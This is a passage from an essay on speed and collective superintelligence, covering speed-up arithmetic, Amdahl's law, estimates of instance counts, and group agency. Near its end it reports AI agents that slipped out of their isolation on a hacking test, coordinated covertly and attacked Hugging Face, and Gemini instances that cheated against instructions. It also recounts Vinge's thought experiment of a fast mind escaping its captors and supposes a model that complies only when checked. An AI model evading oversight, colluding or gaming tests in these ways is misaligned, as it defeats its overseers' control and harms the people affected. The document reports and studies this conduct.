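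How this compares with people depends on how long a person would take to do the same work equally well. If an analyst needed an eight-hour day for a task that Opus 4.8 finishes in 23 minutes, the model would be about 21 times faster. A programmer who translated 500 lines a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to translate the 500,000-line program that AI translated in under two weeks, which would make the AI roughly a hundred times faster. Both human times are guesses. The second ratio may also be a poor measure of how fast any one instance worked, because many instances can translate different files at once.

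### A year in an hour

Thought experiments about speed superintelligence use much larger numbers. In his book, Bostrom considers a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. He writes that at 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Milan (2024) reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

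A mind that runs 10,000 times faster than ours does 10,000 hours of thinking in one hour, which is about 1.14 years' worth.

| Speed-up | Thought in one hour | Thought in one day | How long one second would seem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 4 days | 100 days | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1.14 years | 27 years | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 2,740 years | 11.6 days |

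Bostrom says an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic supports this, because four hours at that speed would give it four and a half years. His claim that a million-fold speedup would fit a millennium of intellectual work into one working day is also roughly right, if the emulation never sleeps. His best-known image is a little off. He describes a friend's teacup falling to the carpet "over the course of several hours". A cup takes 0.39 seconds to fall 75 centimetres, which would seem like 65 minutes at 10,000 times. To seem like three hours, the fall would have to be about 5.7 metres.

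The last column of the table shows the drawback. If this mind asks a human colleague a question and the answer takes ten seconds to arrive, it waits for what seems like more than a day. *Superintelligence 5* mentions two ways to cope, being very small or living in a virtual world. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital computer can slow down or stop for any length of time, so the AI, unlike a person, could also pause until the answer came. Pausing would spare it the boredom, but its project would still be delayed by ten seconds.

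### Vinge's dog

A faster mind gets more time to think, but how useful that time is depends on the mind's abilities. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay described earlier, Vinge (1993) called merely fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He evidently thought not, and he believed that "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, was the better guide to the future.

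Vinge thought that even the weak kind could be dangerous. He asked the reader to imagine being locked at home by captors who think a million times more slowly and allow only limited contact with the outside. A year for the prisoner would be 32 seconds for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of the prisoner's time.

The opposing view starts from the patient human described earlier, who can work through any program by hand if she has enough paper and time. Turing modelled his abstract computing machine of 1936 on a human clerk following rules with a pencil. A dog can't follow written rules. On this view, that ability is a threshold between dogs and humans, and no mind could be to us what we are to dogs.

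The argument is correct about what is possible in principle, but it offers little in practice. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, which takes roughly 98 billion multiplications and additions. A person who did one every second without rest would need 3,100 years to produce a single token, which is about three-quarters of a word. At 10,000 times human speed it would take 113 days, and at a million times, 27 hours. The person would still not know why that token was the right one. Today's models are also well short of superintelligence by the definitions above.

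A better reply to Vinge is that human thought accumulates. Nobody in 1600 could do calculus, and first-year students with the same kind of brain now learn it in a few months. Dogs accumulate nothing comparable over a thousand years. So a very fast human mind would probably get a long way on its own, though the people who made those discoveries also had instruments, experiments and one another. We can't tell from its speed whether such a mind would eventually run into problems that need concepts no human brain can form, which is again the question about quality superintelligence. Bostrom suggested in the Edge essay that better architecture and learning methods might matter even more than processing power.

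Current models provide a little evidence that more thinking time can improve answers. GPT-6 Astra scores higher when users turn up its reasoning effort and it writes more tokens per task. A fast machine can therefore use some of its speed to reason for longer and give better answers, but a poor model that reasons for longer doesn't necessarily match a good one.

### When thinking is only part of the work

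Most projects include steps that faster thinking does nothing to shorten. In the 1960s the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the corresponding point about computers, and people now call the formula Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole project took one unit of time, the accelerated part took *p* and now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the overall speedup is 1 divided by that total.

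Suppose a project takes ten months, of which eight are thinking and two are waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the eight months shrink to about two and a half days, but the waiting still takes two months. The whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. If they think 10,000 times faster, the eight months shrink to 35 minutes, which saves only another couple of days. The speed-up can't exceed 5 however fast they think, because the experiments still take two months.

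| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |

The same limit applies to Claude Fable 5's office work. It took 28.5 minutes per task, including 3.1 minutes running tools. If it had written instantly but the tools had run at the same speed, it would have finished about nine times faster.

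Researchers could get around this limit by reducing the time they spend waiting. If the 100-fold faster researchers in the ten-month project used their extra thinking time to design experiments that take one month instead of two, the overall speed-up would rise from 4.8 to 9.3, far more than they could gain by thinking even faster. They might also replace some experiments with simulations, or run several at once. Amdahl's law would still hold, but the ceiling calculated from it applies only if the researchers keep the same plan.

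Some waiting is hard to plan away. Genewein and colleagues list weather, living organisms, economies and societies among the things that we may be unable to simulate precisely enough, so that experiments on them have to run in real time. Large simulations take time too. And someone has to build things. Ordinary concrete takes about 28 days to reach its rated strength, and an advanced computer chip spends roughly three months in the factory. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, those three months would seem like 2,500 years. It could use them to design a better factory, but it would then have to wait for the concrete. (This matters a good deal for how quickly an AI could improve its own hardware, which a later section takes up.)

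### How much faster would science go?

Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. The AI he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and exists in millions of copies, so he isn't relying on speed alone. He says we should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply, as when an air force has more pilots but no spare planes for them to fly.

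By Amdahl's law, thinking 100 times faster would speed up biologists' work tenfold only if they now spend no more than 9 percent of their time waiting. Amodei says that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years. So his estimate only works if AI removes much of the waiting, and he gives reasons to think it could. Some delays come from a missing idea. Scientists had known of the bacterial immune system called CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks that most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at the same time. Clinical trials are slow, in his view, largely because most drugs barely work and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. The COVID mRNA vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

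He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of it in five to ten. These views are consistent if some of the delay is fixed, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 in one. Suppose that even the best-run programme needs three years of experiments that must be done in sequence. Then nothing that depends on them can arrive in the first year, however clever the researchers are, but a ten-year period leaves seven years in which many projects can finish in parallel.

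Sceptics think the slow steps matter more. *Superintelligence 6*, a later instalment of the same reading group, reports the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that speeding up human thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes will soon become the limit. Amodei says that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised a similar concern, though he doubts that they fully believe it. In 2009 Bostrom started from the opposite assumption, that human brain power is "arguably" the chief factor limiting the development of civilisation. If he is right, *p* is close to 1, and faster thinking would translate almost directly into faster progress.

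How much faster thinking would help depends on the field. Proving theorems takes hardly any equipment, so a mathematician who thought 100 times faster might well get close to 100 times as much done. Particle physics is near the other extreme. Amodei points out that physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, so a superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In chaotic systems, even better data and faster computing bring diminishing returns. If a forecasting error doubles every day, cutting the initial error by a factor of a thousand extends a useful forecast by only about ten days.

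The share of research time spent waiting may also grow as a field matures. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, says that early experiments needed a flake of the material and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable result required stacking pristine sheets of different materials, wiring them in exact positions and then destroying the base underneath. This is one person's account of one subfield, but if it is typical, estimates of *p* based on current laboratories will be too high for future ones.

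Amodei also has critics who think he is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he pictures top human scientists running 100 times faster, when AI could become radically smarter than any of them. Amodei's essay does allow for AI that builds better AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the speed of progress. The commenter has a point, because a smarter system could find ways to avoid experiments that a merely faster one would have to wait for. But some results can't be sped up. Amodei thinks that AI might double the human lifespan within those five to ten years, and he notes that even if it did, we might not know it yet.

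## Scale: how many copies could run and what they could do together

Amodei's forecast for biology relied on millions of copies of an AI as well as on the speed of each one. That number is plausible because a company that has just finished training a model already has the computers to run a huge number of copies.

Training a model takes about two operations per weight for each token of text (a multiplication and an addition) to compute its prediction, and about four more to work out how that weight should change. Running the finished model takes only the first two. So chips that trained a model on a million tokens a second could later write about three million a second, if they worked equally efficiently. Developers need so many chips because a model trains on trillions of tokens and they want to finish within months. Once training ends, the same chips can run many copies of the model at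 once.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are round ones. They are plausible for a large recent model but don't describe any particular one.

1. *Training compute:* 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. *Training time:* 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
3. *Cost of a token:* 10¹² FLOP, which corresponds to a model that uses about 500 billion weights for each token.
4. *Writing speed:* 50 tokens per second for each instance, close to the measured speed of Claude Opus 5.
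5. *Efficiency:* the chips do as many useful operations per second when they run the model as when they trained it.

Dividing the training compute by the training time gives about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, the chips can generate 58 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 1.2 million instances at 50 tokens per second each.

Each would write about 15 times faster than a person talks. The company could instead split the 58 million tokens among, for example, 17 million instances that write at talking speed.

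The answer is only as good as the assumptions, and a tenfold change in any of the first four changes it tenfold.

| Assumption | Value used | Instances if ten times smaller | Instances if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 120,000 | 12 million |
| Training time | 100 days | 12 million | 120,000 |
| Cost of a token | 10¹² FLOP | 12 million | 120,000 |
| Writing speed | 50 tokens per second | 12 million | 120,000 |

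(A shorter training time raises the number because the company would have needed more chips to finish sooner.) If all four were wrong by a factor of ten and every error pushed the answer the same way, it could be as low as 120 or as high as 12 billion. But some errors would partly cancel. A company that uses ten times as much compute for training usually makes the model larger and trains it on more text. If it splits the increase evenly, the model's size and the amount of text each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Every token then takes about 3.2 times as much compute, so the number of instances rises by a factor of about 3.2 rather than ten.

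The fifth assumption is too generous. During training, a chip can fetch a block of weights from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens at once, because the whole text already exists. A model that is writing must finish one token before it starts the next, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token and spends much of its time waiting. Operators reduce this waste by generating text for many users at once, so that one fetch serves them all. But each instance also needs memory for everything it has read and written, and an agent that has read a long program needs a lot. The chip's memory may fill up long before its computing capacity is fully used. Demand also varies over the day, and the company will want some of the chips to train its next model. If all this cut the useful output to a tenth, the chips could run 120,000 instances.

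### Published estimates

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of a longer report by the research organisation Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimate the number of AI chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. AI chips need this fast memory, and shortages of it limit how many chips the industry can produce. Li and Bye conclude that the compute produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. This is far more than in the worked example because it covers the industry's output, not one company's training computers. Delays in building data centres could postpone the chips' use.

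Genewein and colleagues estimate growth by multiplying three trends from the last decade. Every year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms get the same result with about a third of the operations. Together these give a yearly growth of 11.25 times, which they round down to ten, in *effective compute*, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. Ten more years at the rounded rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for each instance that can run today, there could be about ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth.

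*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold each year. The estimate is the product of 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power available to run models and tenfold annual growth in efficiency. The main evidence for the efficiency figure is the falling price of a fixed level of performance. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, so on these figures AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast.

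Applied to the 1.2 million instances of the worked example, the growth rates give very different results within a few years.

| Growth per year | What it assumes | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Better chips and algorithms, no increase in spending (Genewein and colleagues) | 4.8 million | 77 million |
| 10 times | Spending grows too (Genewein and colleagues) | 12 million | 1.2 billion |
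| 25 times | Efficiency grows as fast as prices have fallen (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 30 million | 19 billion |

The gap between 10 and 25 comes from the efficiency figure. Genewein and colleagues have the stock of hardware growing faster (3.75 times a year against 2.5), but they use a factor of 3 for algorithms where MacAskill and Moorhouse use 10 for efficiency. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, they also fall when companies compete harder, which doesn't let a chip run more instances.

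None of these rates can continue forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow by another factor of 10,000 before power and other limits stop them. They expect this, together with better algorithms, to increase effective training compute ten-million-fold over a decade, a thousandth of the increase in the DeepMind extrapolation. Companies may also prefer to use the gains for something other than running more copies. If most useful work requires larger models, each instance will cost more to run and there will be fewer of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as a reason to expect research effort to grow even faster, because a few smarter researchers can achieve more than many less capable ones.

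All of these figures describe what hardware could support, but Anthropic has also published a count of agents at work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. (Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000".) That is a fortieth of the number in the worked example, but it covers only one internal platform and leaves out everything Anthropic runs for its customers. The count is a better guide to how many agents a company now finds useful for its own research than to how many it could run.

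### Copies that learn together

A firm that needs a thousand more human tax accountants has to recruit and train them. If it has one good AI accountant, it can start a thousand more instances as soon as it has the chips, stop them when the tax season ends, and restart them a year later with nothing forgotten. Genewein and colleagues also describe having an instance practise a speciality for many simulated lifetimes before anyone copies it.

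Instances can also pool what they learn. Training calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the last answer. If a thousand instances with the same weights each work on a different case, a computer can average their changes and apply the result to all of them, so every instance learns from all thousand cases. Two surgeons can't do this, because their brains are wired differently and they have to put their experience into words. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this pooling would eventually make the culture of superintelligent AIs evolve much faster than ours.

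At present this happens mainly during training, since a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Sharing records of experience has limits too. Suppose a doctor gives a drug only to her sickest patients. An AI that reads her files without knowing her reasons may conclude that the drug is deadly, a mistake it would avoid if it had chosen the patients itself. Genewein and colleagues also mention N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep general ideas partly because they communicate so slowly and have to compress what they know. Machines that can send each other everything may have less need to compress what they know, though models trained on human writing seem to pick up at least some of our abstractions.

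### The corporation as a test case

Bostrom's book defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A corporation also combines many smaller intellects, so one might ask whether superintelligences already exist.

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, says that we have collective superintelligences only in a limited sense. A corporation can design a whole smartphone, which no individual could do, because the work divides into pieces that one person can understand. One team can work on the camera while another works on the battery. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably would not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did. Bostrom reserves the term for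 groups much more powerful than any that now exist.

The physics example is a guess about a history that never happened. Einstein had help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and David Hilbert was working on equations for the same theory in the month when Einstein completed his. Still, neither of them was an average physicist, and the example seems right about where numbers stop helping. A little probability shows why. Suppose that one researcher has a probability *p* of solving a problem, that attempts are independent, and that everyone can recognise a correct solution. Then the probability that at least one of *k* researchers solves it is

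1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each researcher independently has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, a group of 100 has a 63 percent chance of solving it, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance, a group of 10,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and a group of a million has a chance of one in 1,000. So a large group can reliably solve problems that each member would solve only occasionally, but it helps little with problems far beyond every member.

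AI groups have one big advantage over corporations here, because every member can be a copy of the most capable one. Nobody would copy the average physicist ten thousand times if they could copy Einstein. But ten thousand Einsteins would share his blind spots. He spent roughly the last thirty years of his life on a unified field theory that didn't work, and most of his copies might well have done the same. Their attempts would not be independent, so the formula would overstate their chances of success.

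Shared mistakes do even more damage when nobody can check the answer and the group has to vote. If 101 advisers are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single adviser. Real instances fall somewhere in between, because they share the same training but chance and different instructions lead them to different answers.

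Coordination is the other difficulty. Ten workers who all talk to one another form 45 pairs, a thousand form about half a million, and 1.2 million form about 700 billion. Corporations avoid this by using managers and departments, but that requires many meetings and produces some poor memos. Instances can read a memo in seconds, but somebody still has to decide what to include in it.

A group of expert-level instances could still meet some definitions of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. To match their benchmark of tens of thousands of experts, the group would have to do hundreds of thousands of years of expert work within a year. If each of the 1.2 million instances in the worked example did one expert's work, they would have enough labour for a problem that splits into independent parts. They would fall short on a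 problem where each year's work depends on the previous year's results, unless each instance worked at least ten times faster than a human. The benchmark covers virtually all tasks, so a group that excelled only at problems that can be split up wouldn't qualify.

### Experiments with groups of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests when a group of AI agents does better than one. It compares 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising the agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks come from six benchmarks that cover web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line use. The study keeps the tools, instructions and total compute the same, so that a group can't win simply by using more compute.

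The experiment compared a single agent with groups organised in four ways. In an *independent* group, the agents work separately and the system combines their results at the end. In a *decentralized* group, they exchange messages directly. A *centralized* group has a coordinator that hands out the work and checks it. In a *hybrid* group, the agents have a coordinator and also exchange messages directly.

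The results depended mostly on whether the task could be split up. On financial analysis, where different agents can look into different parts of a question, centralized groups did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralized groups did 9.2 percent better. On game planning, where each step depends on the ones before it, every kind of group did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. These changes are relative, so if a single agent succeeded 30 percent of the time, an 80.8 percent improvement would raise that to 54 percent, and a 70 percent decline would lower it to 9 percent.

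Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to how agents share information. A single agent can use its whole history when it takes the next step. A group has to compress that history into messages, which lose detail and use up tokens that could have gone into the work. Tasks that needed many tools suffered in the same way, because each agent had too little of the token budget left to use them properly.

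By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralized groups amplified them 4.4 times because the coordinator caught some errors before they reached the final result. Adding more agents tended to make performance worse once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of a set of tasks correctly.

The model that Kim and colleagues fitted to these results explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, so the 45 percent threshold is only a tendency. The model was better at choosing a form of organisation, picking the best one for 87 percent of the cases held back for testing. For forecasting, the equal compute matters more. It makes the comparison fair, but it means that the experiment measured whether a group uses a fixed amount of compute more efficiently. A company with a million idle instances would instead need to know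 whether the extra ones add anything at all. Using ten times as much compute for a 20 percent improvement would look very inefficient in this experiment, but it might be well worth it for a cancer drug.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose in larger teams, as coordination took up a growing share. Eight is far fewer than a million, but this result concerns only token use, so a larger team might still have finished sooner or built something better.

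### Swarms of thousands

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that large groups may be a new way to turn computing power into better results, as longer reasoning was in 2024. According to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, so that they can send messages and pursue goals together. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hundreds of agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. A large group can also work with more text than a single instance can take into account at once.

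This weakens the case for extrapolating from the older experiments. If the models in a group had never been trained to work together, their coordination problems may result as much from that lack of training as from anything inherent to groups.

The futurist Ramez Naam takes the opposite view in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that parallel agents mainly add speed. They solve many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains from each additional agent shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems, unless someone finds a much better way to divide those problems up. The formula for independent attempts leads us to expect this when *p* is tiny. Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. His graphs compare results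 at 100 agents with an extrapolation to a billion, and a curve that is reliable at 100 could be badly wrong at a billion.

The 10,000-agent proof is awkward for Naam, because crowds are supposed to be bad at solving famous open problems. But mathematics suits crowds unusually well. The agents can try many approaches at once, and a proof is much easier to check than to find, so one success among thousands of failures is enough. It also isn't clear how much of the result was due to the number of agents and how much to the model. A fair test would give one instance the same total compute and as much time as it needed. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the answer matters much while the underlying models are improving so steadily.

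Most work is harder to check than a proof, and people still do some of the checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic has automated most of the monitoring of its agents. Raj reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of them reach a human.

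## What counts as one system

Anthropic's 30,000 research agents could count as one system, a few systems or 30,000, depending on whether you count owners, models or running copies. Good had already noticed this difficulty in 1962. People who say that there will be only one superintelligence may mean any of at least five things:

- *One model:* every copy runs the same set of weights.
- *One instance:* only a single copy is running, with one memory and one task.
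- *One agent:* however many parts there are, they work together towards one set of goals.
- *One owner:* a single company, state or person has the right to run the system and the means to switch it off.
- *One highest authority:* nobody can overrule it.

An argument for one of these is easily mistaken for an argument for another. If the company with the best model takes the whole market, there will be one owner and one model, but perhaps a billion instances working for people who disagree with one another, under the same governments as before. It would take a further argument to show that a single AI would run the world as its highest authority. Later sections examine the arguments that people have offered for this.

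### Four hard cases

The meanings give different answers in cases like these:

| | Models | Instances | Sets of goals | Owners | Highest authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies serve rival customers | One | A million | Many, some in conflict | One | No |
| Copies learn separately and drift apart | One, then many | Many | One, then perhaps many | One | Only if they still act together and outrank everyone |
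| One planner manages different models | Several | Several or more | One, the planner's | Perhaps several | Only if nobody can overrule the planner |
| Two systems merge | Two, or one joint successor | Any number | One, if the agreement holds | Two, unless the owners merge too | Only if no third party can resist them |

Suppose two law firms on opposite sides of a lawsuit use the same model. One instance drafts the claim while another looks for weaknesses in it. The instances have the same weights and the same owner, but neither sees the other's files. They probably have the same blind spots, so both may miss the same precedent. They may also share some goals, because developers train every copy to follow certain rules, such as refusing to help make a bioweapon. If training had left the model with a goal nobody intended, every copy would have that too, and the copies might be more united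 than their customers realised.

(You can't find the number of instances by counting computers. A large model usually runs across many chips, and each of those chips works for many users at once.)

When copies of a model learn separately, they gradually become different models. Suppose a hospital and a bank start with the same weights, and each lets its copy adjust them after every day's work. After one day the two copies are almost identical. After some years they may have little in common, though there was no clear point at which they became two models. Averaging what the copies have learned works only while they are still similar, because a given weight eventually stops doing the same job in both. An owner who wants to keep one model therefore has to synchronize the copies regularly, and may be unable to if they wait too long. Copies that keep written notes but don't change their weights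 remain one model, though two agents with very different notes can still behave very differently.

A planner can combine several models into one agent. An architect's planning program might send the structural calculations to one company's model, the drawings to another's and the budget to a third's. It's reasonable to call the whole arrangement one system for that purpose, because the models produce one building even though they are different and have different owners. The arrangement is fragile, since any owner could withdraw its model, and a model with aims of its own might follow the planner's instructions only when something was checking its work.

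Two systems can merge in one sense and stay separate in the others. When one AI company buys another, the number of owners falls from two to one, but the weights of both models stay the same. Engineers could also train a single successor on the outputs of both models. Or the two systems could keep their own weights and agree on a compromise between their goals, as Good imagined the American and Russian machines doing at their summit. Suppose one system's goal is to spend a budget on hospitals and the other's is to spend it on railways, and they agree on 60 percent for hospitals. They are still two allies if either can take back its share at any time, but they look more like one agent with both goals if neither can leave and they have a common way of settling new disagreements.

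### When a group is one agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say an agent has a picture of how things are, goals for how things should be, and the ability to act on its surroundings when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright.

The test doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so a group can pass it. A crowd of shoppers fails, although every shopper passes, because the crowd as a whole isn't trying to do anything. A company with a board usually passes because it has forecasts, a plan for next year and staff who act on both, and it can stick to the plan even if every director retires.

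An agent's views also have to be reasonably consistent, and a group's views can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three AI instances advise a company on whether to buy a factory, and all agree that it should buy only if the factory is both cheap and safe.

| | Is it cheap? | Is it safe? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance B | Yes | No | No |
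| Instance C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance follows the rule, but the majority says that the factory is cheap, that it is safe, and that the company shouldn't buy it, which breaks the rule.

List and Pettit proved that a better voting system won't fix this. If a procedure treats every member equally, applies the same rule to every question, and answers each question only from the members' answers to that question, then some combination of consistent members will make it produce inconsistent or incomplete results. The group can avoid this by voting only on whether the factory is cheap and whether it is safe, and working out the decision from those two answers. It then buys the factory, although two of its three members were against it. List and Pettit see this as a reason to treat such a group as an agent in its own right, because its views are consistent but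 can't be worked out from its members' views one question at a time.

Identical instances that have seen the same evidence will mostly agree, so they will rarely have this problem. But a major reason to run many instances is to have them look at different things. A planner that can overrule the others also solves the problem, though the group is then closer to an extension of the planner than to a separate agent.

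The million copies with rival customers fail the test. The two law firms' instances have no common procedure for settling whose argument is right, because a judge decides that, and neither firm would want them to have one. The architect's planner and its models pass, at least while they are designing the building.

A group can have properties that no member has and still not be an agent. A traffic jam has no goals, even though it can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents can fail together in ways that we can't trace to any individual agent, for example when they compete for computing resources.

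The distinction affects what some forecasts mean. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling up, new kinds of AI, and recursive self-improvement. If such a collective passed List and Pettit's test, it could be a superintelligent agent with goals that nobody had given to any of its members. If it failed, it would be more like an economy, which can produce a smartphone but makes no plans of its own.

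### Two groups of agents in 2026

We have some evidence of how groups of AI agents behave when nobody has told them to act as one. In the July attack on Hugging Face, nearly all of the agents ran the same model, but not quite all. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of those involved were instances of an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5 percent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.)

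OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test would score them. That 58 percent understates how united the group was, because some of the 1,200 had finished their runs before the attack began. Of the 533 that METR counts as active on the message board around that time, over 90 percent took part.

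In some ways they behaved like one agent. They kept a shared record of their findings, and METR estimates that a single coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. The agents also developed rules for shared equipment, under which an agent could veto a plan or ask the others to hold off.

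In other ways they coordinated badly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared files after it had asked everyone to wait. After one accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. At least one stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious.

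By List and Pettit's test, the group was perhaps halfway to being an agent, since it had a fairly clear picture of its situation and some common goals, but only a patchy way of settling disagreements. METR's investigators relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that this may have exaggerated the group's coordination.

The attack also shows that sharing an owner is different from sharing a goal. OpenAI owned both models but had not asked any of the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents' common purpose came from their similar tasks and from one another. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have helped.

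In the other case, all the agents did run the same model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who set 100 instances of Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems in a simulated research conference. All had instructions not to cheat, but 9 cheated anyway and 5 more joined in after some hesitation. Another 24 refused and tried to stop or report the others. The remaining 62 never noticed the cheating. So of the 38 agents that knew about it, 24 objected and 14 cheated, although all had the same weights and instructions.

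The two cases suggest that sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing goals. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol worked alongside a different model at Hugging Face, while instances of Gemini denounced one another. Incentives probably explain part of the difference. At the conference, a problem left the pool as soon as one agent had apparently solved it, so an agent that cheated took credit away from the honest ones. At OpenAI, an agent could share a useful discovery without losing anything.

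Shared weights may still make cooperation easier. METR found that agents often understood messages that seemed far too brief for an outsider to follow, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them while working on a similar task. We can't tell how large this effect is from two cases with different models and rules.

### One highest authority

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the usual name to the last of the five meanings. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It would have at least two powers:

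1. It could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether the threat came from inside or outside.
2. It could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

The United Nations has neither power. Even a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because it couldn't control them. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

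Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic, as well as a superintelligent machine, provided that nobody could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. A singleton could contain an enormous number of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does now, and its inhabitants could vote on what it did. A superintelligent singleton might be almost invisible in daily life if it only did something like prevent wars.

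Bostrom's oddest example is a moral code rather than a government. Its followers must treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone joins. Bostrom counts this as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world towards some goal. A code that only forbade theft presumably wouldn't qualify, because people could obey it and still pursue very different goals.

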